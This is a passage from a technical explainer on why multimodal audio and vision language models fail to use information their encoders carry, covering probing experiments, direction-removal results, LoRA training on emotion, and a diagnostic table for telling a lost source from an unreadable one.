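The theory also gives an upper limit on how much accessible information the decoder loses as audio vectors move away from text vectors. An upper limit can't show that any loss occurs, so the evidence for that has to come from the experiments.

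In Qwen2-Audio, removing five directions that text hardly uses slightly improved the model's predictions, even though those directions contained 97.6% of the variation in the audio vectors. Removing five text-like directions, which contained only 1.8% of the variation, made predictions worse. The largest improvement, 11.1%, was in a vision model, but removing random directions from that model also improved predictions by 5.1%, so not all of the gain is specific to directions that text hardly uses.

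The test on emotion is more convincing. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal vectors, picked the correct emotion out of six 55.7% of the time using the last layer of the speech model Ultravox. The model's own answers were right 17.3% of the time, about chance. After LoRA training on emotion questions, with the encoder and projection unchanged, the probe reached 63.2% and the model 61.8%. Most of the information was already in the last layer before this training, but the model had to learn to use it in its answers.

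The claim that a text-trained decoder can extract only text-like information holds for fixed weights, but suitable training can change those weights. An attention loss provides only part of that training. It gives the audio vectors more weight in the calculation, but it doesn't train the later layers to interpret them. If the vectors act as noise in those layers, more attention to them could even do harm. In MAPO, only the accuracy reward can train this interpretation, and it may train perception only weakly.

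### Telling a lost source from an unreadable one

Before choosing a method, a developer can ask the model a short question about the evidence, such as whether a recording contains hoofbeats, and compare the reply with the model's conclusion after long reasoning. If the short reply is wrong, a probe can show whether the encoder's vectors contain the distinction. *Grid2Matrix* (2026) does this for images by training a probe on the encoder's output before the projection and comparing the probe's results with the model's text. The developer can then supply a correct description, as Yang and colleagues' headroom measure does, to see whether the model's reasoning is also at fault.

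| Result | Likely fault | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Short reply right, answer after long reasoning wrong | Source lost during the response | Attention loss, or weights that favour late grounded tokens |
| Short reply wrong, probe succeeds | Model can't read the distinction | Training or rewards that depend on the distinction |
| Short reply wrong, probe at chance | Encoder probably lacks the distinction | Better encoder or more multimodal pre-training |
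| Wrong even with a correct description | Reasoning | Rewards for the content of the reasoning |

In the first case, removing the source halfway through can also show whether the model still needed it.

Probe accuracy needs to be compared with chance. *SonicBench* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 audio systems on basic properties such as pitch and loudness, using two-option questions. Most systems scored near chance, while probes on their frozen encoders reached at least 60%. This suggests that the systems fail to use information their encoders contain, but 60% is only ten points above chance, so the encoders may not contain much information about some properties either.

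Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of an image that a question was about. On 83 examples where the blur barely affected one model's output, probes on six models' encoders detected it with 72–79% accuracy, while the models' top answer changed in 2–11% of cases. Zhang subtracts the second figure from the first and reports gaps of 0.66 to 0.71. Random guessing would give a probe accuracy of 0.5, so most of the gap would remain even if the encoders carried no information about the blur. Detecting blur is also easier than reading the blurred detail.

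By these tests, the wagon recording looks more like a misreading than a lost source, because the starting model's caption was already wrong. Asking the starting model directly whether it could hear hooves would help distinguish the two.
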